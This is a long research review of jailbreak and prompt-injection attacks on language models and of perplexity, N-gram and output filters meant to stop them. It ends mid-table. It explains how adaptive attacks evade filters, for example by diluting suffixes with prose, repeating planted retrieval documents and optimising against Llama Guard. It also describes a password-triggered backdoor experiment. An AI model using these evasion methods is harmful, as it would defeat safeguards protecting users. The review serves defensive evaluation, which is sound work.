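*Prompts have evil twins* (Melamed, McCabe and colleagues, 2023) gives the clearest evidence that the search itself causes the trade-off. Melamed and colleagues took 100 ordinary prompts, had Vicuna-7B answer each one 100 times, and searched for a different prompt for each that would make the same answers likely. The best prompts were often garbled but worked much like the originals. Adding a fluency penalty made the prompts more fluent, but the search without it found the closer match for 70% of the originals.

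In this task, a fluent solution always exists, because the original prompt is plain English and matches itself perfectly. A perfect search with a modest fluency penalty should have found that prompt or one nearly as good. The drop in performance under the penalty must therefore come largely from the difficulty of the search rather than a lack of good fluent prompts. The same may be true of jailbreaks, although nobody can be sure that a strong fluent jailbreak prompt exists.

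The penalised prompts still matched the original better than GPT-4's plain-English guess at it in 81% of cases, compared with 92% for the search without a penalty. Melamed and colleagues also tried a cruder limit, removing about 15,000 of the tokenizer's 32,000 tokens because they didn't appear in a sample of English text. This left fewer odd characters in the prompts and made no significant difference to the match, but restricting the tokens doesn't ensure that they form sentences.

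### Changing several tokens together

Graham and colleagues tried two ways of making larger changes to the prompts to help EPO escape these traps. In one version, GPT-4o regularly rewrites the current prompts, and EPO continues from the results. In the other, EPO keeps the tokens that contribute most to the activation, along with a few random ones, and a language model that can fill gaps in a text replaces the rest. Within the permitted range of perplexity, the rewriting version beat ordinary EPO on 57% of latents and lost on 38%. The gap-filling version won on 60% and lost on 37%.

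Thompson and Sklar's earlier jailbreak search could insert and delete tokens as well as swap them. This helps with words of different lengths, but each step still changes only one token.

Some attacks are hard to find because the prompt has no visible effect until several tokens are right. Graham and colleagues trained models to answer science questions wrongly when the prompt contained a secret password, then used EPO to search for it. EPO found the one-token password "flower" in 5.1% of cases but never found "blooming flower" or "lovely blooming flower". GCG, which has no fluency penalty, found the single word in 2.5% of cases and also failed on the longer passwords, so the penalty was not the main obstacle. Part of a password had no visible effect on the model, so neither search favored prompts that contained one.

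### More natural prompts without a penalty

The target model also affects how natural the prompts are. *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (Jones, Dragan and colleagues, 2023) introduced ARCA, a search for short prompts that make a model produce a given output, such as a toxic comment. The search objective did not reward fluency. The researchers ran ARCA on a 762-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and on GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, then measured the prompts' log perplexity with a version of GPT-3. The GPT-J prompts averaged 0.6 to 5 points lower than the GPT-2 prompts, depending on prompt length. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity was lower by a factor of between 1.8 and about 150.

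A model that predicts language better may respond more to meaning and less to incidental details of spelling and punctuation, so a search guided by its responses would produce more natural text. Two models are too few to establish this, especially as they also differ in training data. Jones and colleagues describe many of the unpenalised prompts as gibberish, and for their showcase examples they added a perplexity term and fixed some of the opening words.

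When it targeted Llama-2-7B, the random-swap attack in the bigram study relied heavily on token pairs that never occur in ordinary text. Against the newer Llama-3.1-8B, it used more common pairs even before the researchers adapted it to the filter.

It is less clear that the trend holds for refusals. GPT-2 and GPT-J had no refusal training, so nothing specifically stopped them from answering a natural request for toxic text. Chatbot developers train their models to refuse such requests, which could push successful attacks away from ordinary language even as models get better at understanding it.

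### Does a penalty make prompts easier to interpret?

Cardoso and colleagues tested whether a fluency penalty raises activation by steering the search away from gibberish where it would get stuck, and whether it makes the resulting prompts easier for people to interpret.

The first test ran GCG with an added penalty on 50 latents, most of them difficult, using λ values of 0.3, 1, 3 and 9. Higher values hindered the search across the whole set. However, some latents reach much higher activations than others, so at the same λ the penalty may dominate the search for one latent and hardly matter for another.

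For the second test, three raters, one of whom co-wrote the study, judged prompts for 60 latents. For each latent, they saw an explanation, some real texts that activate it strongly, and three prompts in random order: one from plain GCG, one from GCG with a λ of 1, and one from ADAPT, the study's new method. They scored each prompt from 1 (no visible pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern that matched the real texts). Agreement between raters was moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.650, which is read on the same scale as Cohen's kappa.

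The penalty made no significant difference to the ratings. The success of the search mattered more. For plain GCG, prompts with higher activation tended to get higher ratings, with a correlation of 0.645. A prompt that strongly activates a latent for magnets probably contains words about magnets, which a reader can spot among fragments.

These ratings don't measure readability. A string of nonsense around the word "magnet" could earn a 5 without being readable. The test shows that a moderate penalty didn't help people identify a latent's concept, but a reviewer reading a jailbreak wouldn't be trying to do that.

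Some uses of fluency may still help. ADAPT's prompts got clearly higher ratings than those from both versions of GCG. ADAPT starts from text to which the model assigns high probability, uses likely tokens for about half of its later changes, and applies a penalty that is weak at first and grows during the search. It can also exempt prompts below a chosen perplexity from the penalty, which combines a penalty with a limit. We can't tell from the ratings which of these features helped, but starting with a weak penalty leaves the early search freer to find a strong prompt.

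On ordinary tasks, a fluency term can even improve results. *Toward Human Readable Prompt Tuning* (2022) searched for prompts that help a model classify texts, and found that adding a small fluency term lowered the prompts' perplexity and raised accuracy. The term may have kept the search from fitting quirks of its training examples. Models aren't trained to resist classification prompts, so this result is weak evidence about jailbreaks.

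### Length in place of free choice

Fluent text leaves an attacker fewer choices per token, so a fluent attack may need more tokens. A free choice among 32,000 tokens is about 15 bits, since 2^15 is roughly 32,000. At a perplexity of 30, each token is on average like a choice among 30, or about 4.9 bits. A suffix of 20 freely chosen tokens therefore has about 300 bits of choice. Matching that takes about 61 tokens at a perplexity of 30 and about 90 at a perplexity of 10.

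This calculation counts all possible texts, whether or not they work as attacks. If successful attacks are more common among sentences than among random strings, a fluent attack can be shorter than calculated.

*Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (Fort, 2023) provides some support for thinking in bits. Fort measured how many output tokens an attacker could dictate exactly by altering the model's internal activations, and found that this number grew in proportion to the number of input tokens the attacker controlled. Across models of very different sizes, fixing one bit of output took about 16 to 25 bits of input. Changing ordinary tokens instead of activations had a similar effect per bit. At that rate, 300 bits of input would fix 12 to 19 bits of output, or about one freely chosen token. A jailbreak needs a certain kind of answer but not exact wording, so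 an attacker can't use Fort's ratio to work out how long a prompt has to be.

Thompson and Sklar tested length in a search that rewarded fluency. They started with prompts of different lengths, let each grow or shrink by no more than 10%, and averaged five runs per starting length. Longer prompts reached a lower combined loss for attack and fluency. Part of that gain may be unrelated to attack strength, because longer texts tend to have lower perplexity. The experiment also didn't include a search without a fluency penalty, so it can't show that fluent attacks need extra length more than gibberish attacks do.

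Jain and colleagues had more success with 10-token suffixes than with 20-token ones when they penalised perplexity, so longer suffixes do not always work better in practice. Their search used GCG's single-token swaps at a fixed length. Extra tokens give such a search more freedom in theory, but they also give it more words to fix one token at a time.

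## Do perplexity filters hold against attackers who optimise against them?

In the first tests, in 2023, perplexity filters held up well even against adaptive attacks, meaning attacks whose designers knew which defence they had to get past. Researchers with better methods have since got past whole-prompt, windowed and N-gram filters, although some of these filters still made attacks less successful or increased the computation they needed.

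### The tests of 2023

Jain and colleagues tested two perplexity filters on five open chat models with six or seven billion parameters. Each model computed the perplexity of the prompts it received. One filter used the perplexity of the whole prompt, and the other split the prompt into chunks of 10 tokens and used the highest perplexity of any chunk. They set each filter's threshold at the highest score of any request in AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests in plain English, so these requests always passed.

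The windowed filter blocked all ordinary GCG prompts, and the whole-prompt filter let through 1% on one model and none on the other four. Without a filter, the GCG suffixes worked on 79% of requests to Vicuna-7B and 96% of requests to Guanaco-7B.

Jain and colleagues then gave the attacker full knowledge of the filter and added perplexity to GCG's objective, using the weighted loss described earlier. With a weight of 0.1 on perplexity, nearly all the prompts passed the whole-prompt filter and about 20% passed the windowed one. But at that weight the attack worked only about as often as the plain request without the suffix, and at higher weights it succeeded less often than the plain request.

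Another test kept the weight at 0.1 and varied the length of the suffix:

| Suffix length | Attack success rate (ASR), no filter | Passed the windowed filter |
|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens | 34% | 27% |
| 10 tokens | 52% | 32% |
| 20 tokens | 32% | 17% |

The 10-token result doesn't fit well with the conclusion that fluent suffixes were useless. The 52% compliance rate with these suffixes is well above the rates without any suffix, which were 5% for Vicuna and 31% for Guanaco. A real attack also has to pass the filter. If passing and working were independent, about 17% of the 10-token prompts would do both, and the share can't exceed 32%. The filter still stopped most attacks, but simply changing the suffix length made the attack much stronger, so the search had probably not come close to the best attack it could find.

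The filters also flagged too many ordinary prompts. On AlpacaEval, a set of normal user instructions, the whole-prompt filter flagged 6.3% on average and the windowed filter 8.9%. With Guanaco as the scorer, the windowed filter flagged 16%. The threshold was the highest score among AdvBench requests, which are short and similar, so it was probably too low for more varied text. Jain and colleagues considered dropping about one in ten harmless prompts untenable. They suggested sending flagged prompts to other defences instead, or using the flags to help identify malicious users.

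Jain and colleagues blamed the adaptive attack's failure on weak text optimisers. An attack on an image classifier can change every pixel by a tiny amount, so an optimiser can usually satisfy two goals at once. GCG has to swap whole tokens, and it already needed 100,000 to a million times as much computation as an image attack. They called developing better text optimisers the most important open question. If they were right about the cause, the filter's success was only weak evidence that strong, fluent suffixes don't exist.

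### Hiding a suffix in the average

One method got past the whole-prompt filter without a better optimiser. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan, 2024) replaced the usual ban on harmful content with a trivial rule that the model must never write the word "purple". A defence against real jailbreaks can fail because it defines harm badly or because it doesn't enforce a good definition. The one-word rule is perfectly defined, so any failure must come from enforcement.

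Kim and colleagues fine-tuned three open models until they avoided the word in all their answers to 285 new questions. GCG suffixes made the models use it again nearly every time. A perplexity filter in front of the models stopped all of these attacks.

The defence's success rate fell sharply when Kim and colleagues added ordinary prose to the attack prompts, which reduces the suffix's weight in the average over the whole prompt. The defence then succeeded on none of the test questions with a fine-tuned Llama, 6.7% with Vicuna and 24.2% with Llama-2-7B-Chat. Almost all the attack prompts had a lower perplexity than any of the natural questions.

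Kim and colleagues go too far in concluding that no classifier based on perplexity or length could have stopped this attack. The suffix was as strange as before, so a sliding window could probably have found it, as one often did with the diluted suffixes that Mura and colleagues tested. Scores lower than those of every natural question are also easy to separate, although a filter that blocked them would block long, well-written prompts too. The experiment shows that filters that average over the whole prompt fail, but not whether windowed ones hold. Making a model write one word is also much easier than getting a detailed harmful answer, so the rates don't carry over to real jailbreaks.

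### A stronger search against windowed filters

*An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* reports a test of windowed filters against the random-swap attack, the long-template method that Mura and colleagues call the Simple Adaptive Attack. The researchers attacked Llama-2-7B with 50 requests from HarmBench. They set each filter's threshold to pass 99.9% of ordinary instructions and adapted the attack to each filter separately.

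| Filter | ASR | Median computation (operations) | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 3.4 × 10<sup>16</sup> | 1 |
| N-gram perplexity | 62% | 5.2 × 10<sup>16</sup> | 1.5 |
| Windowed self-perplexity | 62% | 2.3 × 10<sup>17</sup> | 6.8 |

Each filter reduced the number of successful requests from 45 to 31 out of 50. With so few requests, each 62% success rate has a margin of error of about 13 points, so the filters may not be equally effective. The prompts optimised against windowed self-perplexity also all passed a whole-prompt filter. An attack aimed only at the whole-prompt filter could have relied on dilution and would probably have succeeded on more than 62% of requests.

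Adapting to the N-gram filter weakened this attack more on Llama-2-7B than on any of the other nine models in the study's main benchmark.

The attack probably did better than GCG had in 2023 partly because its template already helps persuade the model, so the suffix has less to do. The filters were also much more lenient, flagging about 0.1% of harmless prompts, compared with 6% to 9% for Jain and colleagues' filters. When the researchers lowered the N-gram threshold so that only 95% of ordinary text passed, they struggled to get the attack's success rate above 25%.

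Few services could use such a strict threshold. The 5% applies to windows, and a prompt contains many windows, so the filter would probably wrongly flag several times that share of ordinary prompts.

The suffixes remained unreadable after they were adapted to pass the N-gram filter. The adaptation lowered their median N-gram perplexity from about 12 million to 36,045, just below the limit of 38,276. Their perplexity under Llama-2-7B fell from 784,487 to 56,338, which is still typical of gibberish. The 62% success rate under the N-gram filter therefore comes from strings with fewer rare token pairs, not from readable text. The result for windowed self-perplexity is better evidence about fluency, but even that limit must be loose enough to pass nearly all the strange passages in ordinary prompts.

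### Does a higher cost count as security?

The two filters stopped the attack equally often, but self-perplexity takes the attacker far more computation to check. The attacker has to run every candidate through a language model, whereas looking up N-gram counts takes almost no computation.

The N-gram researchers see the extra compute needed for an attack as a drawback. They think it makes the model's weakness harder to find without making the model more robust, because the attack succeeds just as often once someone runs the full search. If most research groups lack the compute for a proper attack, a weak defence will look strong, which the researchers call "security by obscurity". When a filter takes little compute to run, many groups can build adaptive attacks against it, and developers find out how vulnerable their models are. The researchers suspect that the early failures to beat self-perplexity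 filters gave this false sense of security.

Jain and colleagues, however, argue that a defence that makes attacks require much more computation is valuable even if a determined attacker can beat it, because real attackers have limited resources. They mention a defence for image classifiers that nobody had broken, although some analyses suggested that it was insecure and simply took too much computation to attack. They also hope that researchers might one day prove the minimum computation needed to break a given defence.

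The attacker knew everything here, so "obscurity", which usually refers to a secret design, is not quite the right word. Like encryption, the self-perplexity filter relies on making attacks take more work. But the filter multiplied the attacker's work by about seven, whereas a slightly longer encryption key multiplies it by an enormous factor.

The filters added little computing time in absolute terms. One data-centre graphics processor can perform roughly 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second. At that speed, the median attack takes about 6 minutes without a filter, 9 minutes with the N-gram filter and 39 minutes with windowed self-perplexity. An extra half hour is unlikely to deter an attacker who wants one harmful answer. Someone who needs separate prompts for 10,000 requests would use about 6,500 hours of processor time with windowed self-perplexity, compared with 950 without a filter,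 which might be an obstacle.

Requiring more computation for an attack also protects a model only if every attacker has to do that computation. The N-gram paper acknowledges that its measure would count a ready-made jailbreak from a public list as needing none. The researchers expect developers to patch such prompts in newer models, so that published attacks soon stop being useful. However, they also tested prompts optimised under various thresholds on six larger models, including GPT-4o, and success stayed high on most of them. An attacker may therefore need to search only once, on a small open model. On this evidence, the extra computation needed to beat a self-perplexity filter delays attackers but should not be counted as robustness.

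### Fluent suffixes at low cost

*Logit-Gap Steering* (Li and Liu, 2025) searches for suffixes with much less computation. It builds them from tokens to which the target model already assigns high probability, and ranks these tokens by how far they shift the model from refusing towards agreeing. Many of the suffixes resemble a chatbot's polite phrases. The suffixes had a median perplexity of 23, compared with 29,885 for GCG.

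Li and Liu's method found eight suffixes in about two minutes on one graphics processor, while the original GCG method took about five hours to find one. It needed about one seventeenth of the computation used by a newer, faster version of GCG. Li and Liu searched only on models with at most about two billion parameters, but the suffixes also worked on models of the same family with up to 72 billion.

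They tested the suffixes on 13 open models with 520 requests and a filter that blocked prompts with a whole-prompt perplexity above 1,000. Each method had eight suffixes, and a request counted as a success if any of them worked:

| Suffixes | ASR without filter | ASR with filter |
|---|---|---|
| Li and Liu's method | 76.9% | 76.0% |
| GCG | 64.7% | 1.0% |
| Random characters | 54.4% | 52.7% |

The random characters, a useful control, aren't fluent by any normal standard, but their perplexity of 871 was below the limit, and the request in front of them usually lowered the average further. Passing this filter is therefore weak evidence that a text reads naturally. The random suffixes probably worked so often because Li and Liu ended all three kinds of suffix with a few words of agreement, which can by themselves push a model towards complying. With only one suffix per request, all three methods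 succeeded about 31% of the time. Li and Liu's suffixes did better in groups of eight because they tended to fail on different requests.

Li and Liu conclude from the test only that filters tuned to catch gibberish like GCG's are not enough by themselves to stop suffixes that take little compute to generate and whose perplexity overlaps with that of ordinary instructions. They suggest that scoring only the suffix might help, but did not test this.

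Keeping the scorer secret would not have helped much either. Jain and colleagues had argued that defenders should concentrate on attackers who can't inspect the detector. Li and Liu repeated the test with GPT-2 as the scorer, which they had not used in their search, and their suffixes still succeeded on 76.4% of requests. A polite English phrase is predictable to almost any language model, so it doesn't depend on a blind spot in one scorer, as an optimised string may.

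The attack did not carry over to every model. On Claude Haiku 4.5, a commercial model, suffixes found on open models succeeded on 5.4% of requests. The words of agreement alone succeeded on 4.0%, and the difference could be due to chance.

### Instructions hidden in other text

Adaptive attacks on perplexity filters also work in prompt injection. *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) studies agents, which are language models that can use tools such as an email program or a payment service. The attacker hides an instruction in text that a tool returns, such as a product review. The study used 100 test cases and counted an attack as successful when the agent took the harmful action, which is easier to check than whether an answer is harmful.

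| Attack | Vicuna-7B agent | Llama-3-8B agent |
|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction, no filter | 56% | 9% |
| With a GCG string, perplexity filter | 24% | 22% |
| With an adaptive string, perplexity filter | 76% | 61% |

The filter detected 65% of the cases with GCG strings but only 1% of those with adaptive strings. The adaptive attack was more successful with the filter in place than the plain instruction was without a filter.

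Zhan and colleagues made the adaptive strings with the left-to-right search that Zhu and colleagues published in 2023, the same year as Jain and colleagues' tests. The search's success supports Jain and colleagues' view that GCG was a poor tool for finding fluent attacks.

Zhan and colleagues gave the attacker full access to the agent and the filter. They set the filter's threshold at the highest perplexity among the tool responses that contained plain injected instructions. A stricter filter might have caught more of the adaptive strings, but they did not measure how often the filter would flag harmless text, so we can't tell from this test how much a stricter one would affect ordinary users.

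Some attackers may not need a search to get past a perplexity filter. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) studied documents that an attacker plants in a collection from which a language model retrieves information. The researchers used GPT-2 to compare the perplexity of 100 malicious documents with that of 100 genuine ones. The malicious text had higher perplexity at first, but repeating it within the same document brought its perplexity below that of the genuine texts. The researchers conclude that perplexity is inadequate as a primary defence against their attack. A separate check for repetition could probably catch this trick, since few genuine documents contain the same passage several times.

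### Perplexity penalties in 2026

In 2023, adding a perplexity penalty made GCG ineffective, but a newer search method works well with one. *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (2026) reports that, against Llama-3-8B with a perplexity filter, its attack succeeded on 85.4% of HarmBench requests with the penalty and 16.7% without it. The prompts' perplexity under the target model was 78 with the penalty and 949 without it. Because both success rates were measured with the filter in place, they don't show whether the penalty weakened the prompts as jailbreaks.

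The attack's objective also includes a term for evading Llama Guard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. With Llama Guard in place, the attack succeeded on 87.5% of requests when it used this term and on none when it did not. Replacing the perplexity filter with a content classifier therefore does not guarantee protection against an attacker who can optimise against the classifier.

Attacks that are fluent from the start don't have to adapt, and the filter in *Breaking the Assumptions* flagged none of them. The filter that did best in tests by Mura and colleagues, which used a specially retrained scorer, might be harder to beat. But the attacks it stopped were not optimised against it, and Jain and colleagues had the same kind of evidence before they tried an adaptive attack.

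### Checking the answer as well as the prompt

A filter on the model's answers has the advantage of checking directly for what the defender wants to prevent. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, a program that rejects every answer containing "purple" enforces the rule perfectly, however the prompt is worded. No perfect test exists for harmful content. Checking answers also takes time and makes it harder to show them word by word as the model writes. Kim and colleagues still recommend output filters as a baseline for research on defences.

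Li and Liu tested this kind of filter too, using Llama Guard 3 to check the 13 models' answers. Attack success fell from 76.9% to 17.5% for their own suffixes, from 64.7% to 8.5% for GCG and from 54.4% to 6.1% for random characters. Llama Guard blocked between 52% and 56% of answers for each method, so fluent wording did not help the attacker evade it.

Adding the perplexity filter to Llama Guard made almost no difference to Li and Liu's suffixes, which still succeeded on about 17% of requests. But the filter reduced GCG's success rate from 8.5% to at most 1.0%, so it remained useful against attackers who had not adapted to it.

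## How much success is lost when every attack must pass the same fluency test?

To find out what fluency costs, researchers have to compare readable and unreadable attacks under the same conditions. The comparison that readers usually meet does not do this. Thompson and Sklar set their own attack, FLRT, beside six others on Llama-2-7B:

| Attack | Attack success rate (ASR) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
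| FLRT | 96.0% | 32.9 |
| COLD-Attack | 67.1% | 26.5 |
| GCG | 56.0% | over 100,000 |
| ASETF | 37.0% | 32.6 |
| AutoDAN (the left-to-right search) | 31.0% | 769.3 |
| AdvPrompter | 23.4% | 86.8 |
| BEAST | 12.0% | "low" |

ASETF turns finished GCG strings into fluent text, and COLD-Attack uses penalties to keep its prompts fluent. At face value, fluency does not reduce attack success, since the two most successful attacks have perplexities of about 33 and 27, and the third most successful produces gibberish.

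### Why the table can't give the price of fluency

The rows come from different papers, which used different judges. Thompson and Sklar had GPT-4o grade the answers, while some of the earlier papers only searched them for certain phrases. Chouldechova and colleagues liken such a comparison to a medical trial that compares three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another. Both numbers may be correct, but the difference between them doesn't show which treatment is better.

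The perplexities aren't comparable either. Earlier papers scored only the text the attack added, whereas Thompson and Sklar scored the whole user message, including the request. Suppose a 20-token suffix with a perplexity of 100,000 follows a 15-token request with a perplexity of 30. Together they have a perplexity of about 3,100, so GCG's figure would be far lower if Thompson and Sklar had scored it as they scored their own prompts.

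FLRT also differs from GCG in its objective. GCG searches for prompts that make the model open its reply agreeably, but Llama 2 often agrees and then refuses. Thompson and Sklar therefore trained a copy of the target to comply with harmful requests, then searched for prompts that would make the original model behave like the copy. This better objective would probably have helped a gibberish attack too. They would have had to run the same search without its fluency penalty to measure how much success is lost to fluency. They mention that a heavier penalty weakens the attack, but the table doesn't show by how much.

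Even the GCG figure is a weak baseline. It is the success rate for suffixes optimised on one request at a time, whereas Zou and colleagues reached 84% on the same model with a single suffix optimised on many requests.

The 96% runs used neither of FLRT's two remedies for unreadable text, so their perplexity of 33 overstates how readable their repetitive prompts are.

### A single prompt made with the remedies

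The universal prompt that Thompson and Sklar made with both remedies succeeded on 90% of new requests with Llama-2-7B, 88% with Phi-3-mini and 90% with Vicuna-7B, at perplexities between 106 and 124. This is a better result for fluency than the 96%, because the search couldn't lower the prompt's perplexity as easily through repetition.

The prompt succeeded only 3% of the time on Llama-3-8B, which the search had not used, although prompts tailored to that model and to single requests had reached 93%. It worked on 69% of requests with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 12% to 15% with three versions of GPT-4, all now old models. The prompt seems to depend on details of the models it was fitted to, as GCG suffixes often do, because a prompt that persuaded models through its meaning should have worked better on Llama 3.

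Most of its strength also comes from its least readable part. The prompt has a long, dreamy passage of English before the request and a much shorter jumble of unclosed brackets and broken formatting instructions after it. Removing the long passage reduced success on Llama-2-7B from 90% to 43%, while removing only the short jumble reduced it to 1%. Because the long passage contains most of the tokens, it largely determines the perplexity of the whole prompt.

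### Five attacks, one filter

*An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* reports a much better controlled comparison. The researchers ran five attacks on ten open models, using the same 300 HarmBench requests. Every model had the same cautious system prompt (the standing instruction that precedes a conversation), and the same classifier judged every answer. They also counted the computation each attack used, including that of any helper models.

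GCG and the random-swap attack with its long template search over tokens without regard for fluency. The other three attacks, BEAST, PAIR and the AutoDAN that evolves handwritten jailbreaks, produce fairly fluent text by design.

Each attack then had to pass the bigram filter, which blocks a prompt if any eight-token stretch contains too many rare token pairs. The researchers adapted all five to it. PAIR, for example, asks its helper model for another prompt when one fails, and AutoDAN discards the failing variants in each generation. They tried several adaptations of each attack and reported the best. The average ASRs over the ten models were as follows:

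| Attack | No filter | Filter, attack not adapted | Filter, attack adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random-swap | 89% | 0% | 82% |
| GCG | 28% | 1% | 24% |
| AutoDAN | 22% | 16% | 19% |
| PAIR | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | 10% | 9% | 10% |

(For unadapted GCG behind the filter, the paper prints an average of 0.09, but that is the sum of the ten rates. Their mean is about 0.01.)

The middle column shows why fluent attacks can look like the only practical ones. If a researcher tests published attacks unchanged against a filtered model, the token searches fail and AutoDAN does best. When every attacker knows about the filter, the token searches do best again. The filter lowered the random-swap attack's success rate by 7 percentage points, or about one success in 13, and GCG's by 4 points, or about one in seven.

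Most prompts from PAIR and BEAST already passed the fluency test, so their average success rates did not fall. Their rates rose slightly on some models, such as PAIR's from 2% to 5% on Llama-3.2-1B. These increases are probably due to chance, since the filter gives the attacker no new options.

### The cost varies between models

An average loss of 7 points hides large differences. These are the random-swap attack's rates on six of the ten models:

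| Target model | No filter | Adapted to the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 82% | 63% |
| Llama-3-8B | 95% | 80% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 95% | 81% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 96% |
| Gemma-7B | 46% | 45% |
| Starling-7B | 96% | 96% |

The first three models account for three quarters of the total loss across all ten. On the other seven, the attack's success rate fell by 5 points or less. With 300 requests, a rate near 90% has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the filter may not have reduced success on several models.

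Newer models were not consistently harder to attack. Among the six Llama models, the oldest small one, Llama-2-7B, resisted the adapted attack best. Gemma-7B resisted it even better, for a reason unrelated to fluency. The search quickly made Gemma-7B likely to begin with the desired word, but the model often refused immediately afterwards. It refused this way only with the cautious system prompt.

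### Did gibberish win, or the template?

The researchers conclude that token searches outperform attacks designed to be fluent. The random-swap attack did so on all ten models. GCG did so on average, but adapted GCG beat all three fluent attacks on only six models. AutoDAN succeeded more often than GCG on Gemma-2-2B (50% against 30%) and Starling (64% against 56%), and on Llama-3.2-1B BEAST succeeded 14% of the time while GCG never did.

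The case for gibberish therefore rests mainly on the random-swap attack, but much of that attack is readable. It wraps the request in a long handwritten template and optimises only a 25-token suffix. In *TROPT*, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026) tested this template among eight ways of improving a token search against Gemma-3-12B, and measured how well each resulting suffix worked on 100 new requests. The template gave the best results, with average scores above 60% in every run, and they attributed its success mainly to the template itself rather than the optimised tokens.

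Some results from the N-gram benchmark fit this explanation. On Vicuna-13B, the random-swap attack used the same few token pairs in nearly all its suffixes, so it hardly needed to search. On Starling, restricting the suffix did not change the success rate. But on Llama-2-7B the restriction lowered it by 19 points, so the suffix must have had some effect there. Running the template with a plain English sentence in place of the suffix would separate the template's effect from the suffix's on each model.

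The fluent attacks may also have been at a disadvantage because computation was counted but not equalized across attacks, and each attack kept its own stopping rule. GCG could test up to 256,000 candidates per request, while PAIR could try at most 60 prompts, although each PAIR prompt needs a call to a large helper model.

The shared system prompt may have hurt PAIR more than it hurt GCG. Mura and colleagues used the same judge and an overlapping set of HarmBench requests, but left each model with its default system prompt. On Vicuna-13B, they measured success rates of 66.0% for PAIR and 89.9% for GCG, compared with 19% and 70% in the N-gram benchmark. GCG had the higher success rate in both studies, but PAIR's rate was more than three times as high with the default prompt, while GCG's was less than a third higher. The system prompt is the most likely cause, though the studies may have set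 up PAIR differently in other ways.

The ranking of attacks can also depend on how developers trained the target. Mura and colleagues included R2D2, a model trained to resist automatically optimised attacks. Even without a filter, GCG's gibberish prompts never succeeded against it, so an attacker would lose no success by switching to readable ones. PAIR succeeded on 57.2% of requests and TAP, a relative of PAIR, on 78.6%.

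### How strict is the fluency test?

The losses in the N-gram benchmark are small partly because its test is lenient. The threshold of 38,276 admits 99.9% of short stretches of ordinary text, and an unreadable prompt can still stay below it. In one example, the suffix found without a filter mixes several alphabets with scraps of code. The adapted suffix for the same request consists mostly of short English words, but they don't form sentences. The benchmark therefore measures how much success attacks lose when they must avoid very rare token pairs, which is less than they would lose if they had to read naturally.

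On Llama-2-7B, the random-swap attack succeeded 90% of the time without a filter, 62% at the lenient threshold, and only about 25% at the stricter threshold, which let 95% of ordinary text pass. On this model at least, the fluency test removed about a third of the attack's successes at the lenient threshold and nearly three quarters at the stricter one.

This result probably overstates the loss of success on other models, because the filter had reduced the attack's success most on Llama-2-7B. A poor search may also explain part of the drop. When the researchers tried the prompts from the strict settings on larger models, success did not fall in proportion. They suggest that adapted attacks find features that work on many models, and they leave open whether a better search would also do well on Llama-2-7B. For the random-swap attack, the template is another possible reason, since every target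 receives it regardless of the suffix.

The same attack can lose very different amounts of success under different filters. In *Diagnose Before You Refine* (2026), a GPT-2 perplexity filter left ASR on Qwen2.5-7B unchanged, at 57% for PAIR and 76% for TAP. On Vicuna-13B, Mura and colleagues' strictest filter cut PAIR's ASR from 66.0% to 18.9% and TAP's from 70.0% to 14.5%.

PAIR's drop in success under the stricter filter doesn't mean its prompts are gibberish, because that filter relied on the specially retrained scorer, which probably reacts to text that resembles a jailbreak as well as to odd wording. Mura and colleagues attribute the drop to bursts of high perplexity in the long prompts that PAIR and TAP generate. On Vicuna-13B, these prompts were more than six times the length of the original request.

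Their own attack keeps the request short and replaces some words with synonyms, using the target's internal activations to choose words that make the request look harmless to the model. With the filter, its success rate on Vicuna-13B fell only from 74.8% to 66.7%. Averaged over 13 models, it succeeded less often than the random-swap attack without a filter (42% against 54%) but far more often with one (39% against 1%). However, nobody had adapted the random-swap attack to this filter. Its drop from 54% to 1% is like the drop from 89% to 0% in the N-gram benchmark, where adapting the attack brought it back to 82%. An adapted attack might recover less against the stricter filter, but this would need to be tested.

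### Which token pairs do the attacks use?

Because the bigram filter relies on counts of token pairs, the researchers could also check how common the pairs in successful attacks are. They ranked all token pairs in Dolma, the filter's reference collection, from most to least frequent, and looked up the pairs from the successful prompts in that ranking.

On Llama-2-7B, adapting the random-swap attack moved it from pairs that never occur in Dolma towards common ones, as expected, because the adapted version could use only the 100,000 most likely pairs. On Llama-3.1-8B, the attack already used fairly common pairs before it was adapted, and the filter lowered the adapted version's success rate by only one point. The filter still blocked all the unadapted prompts, so they must have contained some very rare stretches of text.

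The researchers think that developers may have trained Llama 3.1 on adversarial prompts, so gibberish works less well on it. If that is right, requiring fluency should reduce attack success less on newer models, because their training has already pushed attackers towards more ordinary text. The evidence is thin, however. Llama-3-8B came out only a few months before Llama 3.1, and the filter still lowered the attack's success rate on it by 15 points.

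Differences between tokenizers could also explain part of the shift. The filter counts pairs of tokens from Llama 2's vocabulary of about 32,000, but the attack on Llama 3.1 chooses from 128,000 tokens, many of them longer. When the filter splits a long token into smaller ones, the pairs inside it are usually common, even if the word makes no sense in context.

A second analysis traced each pair to the part of Dolma where it occurs most, such as books, Reddit, scientific papers or code. On most models, both adapted token searches relied heavily on pairs from code. On Llama-2-7B, GCG used a much larger share of pairs from Reddit and a smaller share from code than Dolma contains, while the random-swap attack's mix was close to Dolma's.

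The researchers present this as a way to understand how attacks exploit different models. It doesn't show that a model learned its weakness from Reddit or from code, because a pair can be common in a source for many reasons. It is more informative about the filter, which treats brackets and fragments of commands as ordinary in any text, though they are normal in a program and strange in a letter. A service whose users never paste code could count pairs only in ordinary prose, which would make the test stricter without blocking many more of its users.

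### What the judge does to the comparison

All these rates depend on the judge. To choose one, two of the researchers read 2,000 answers from four models without knowing which attack or model had produced them. They counted an answer as a success only if it was both harmful and relevant to the request. They then compared six automatic judges with their own labels:

| Judge | Agreement | Failures it accepted | Successes it missed |
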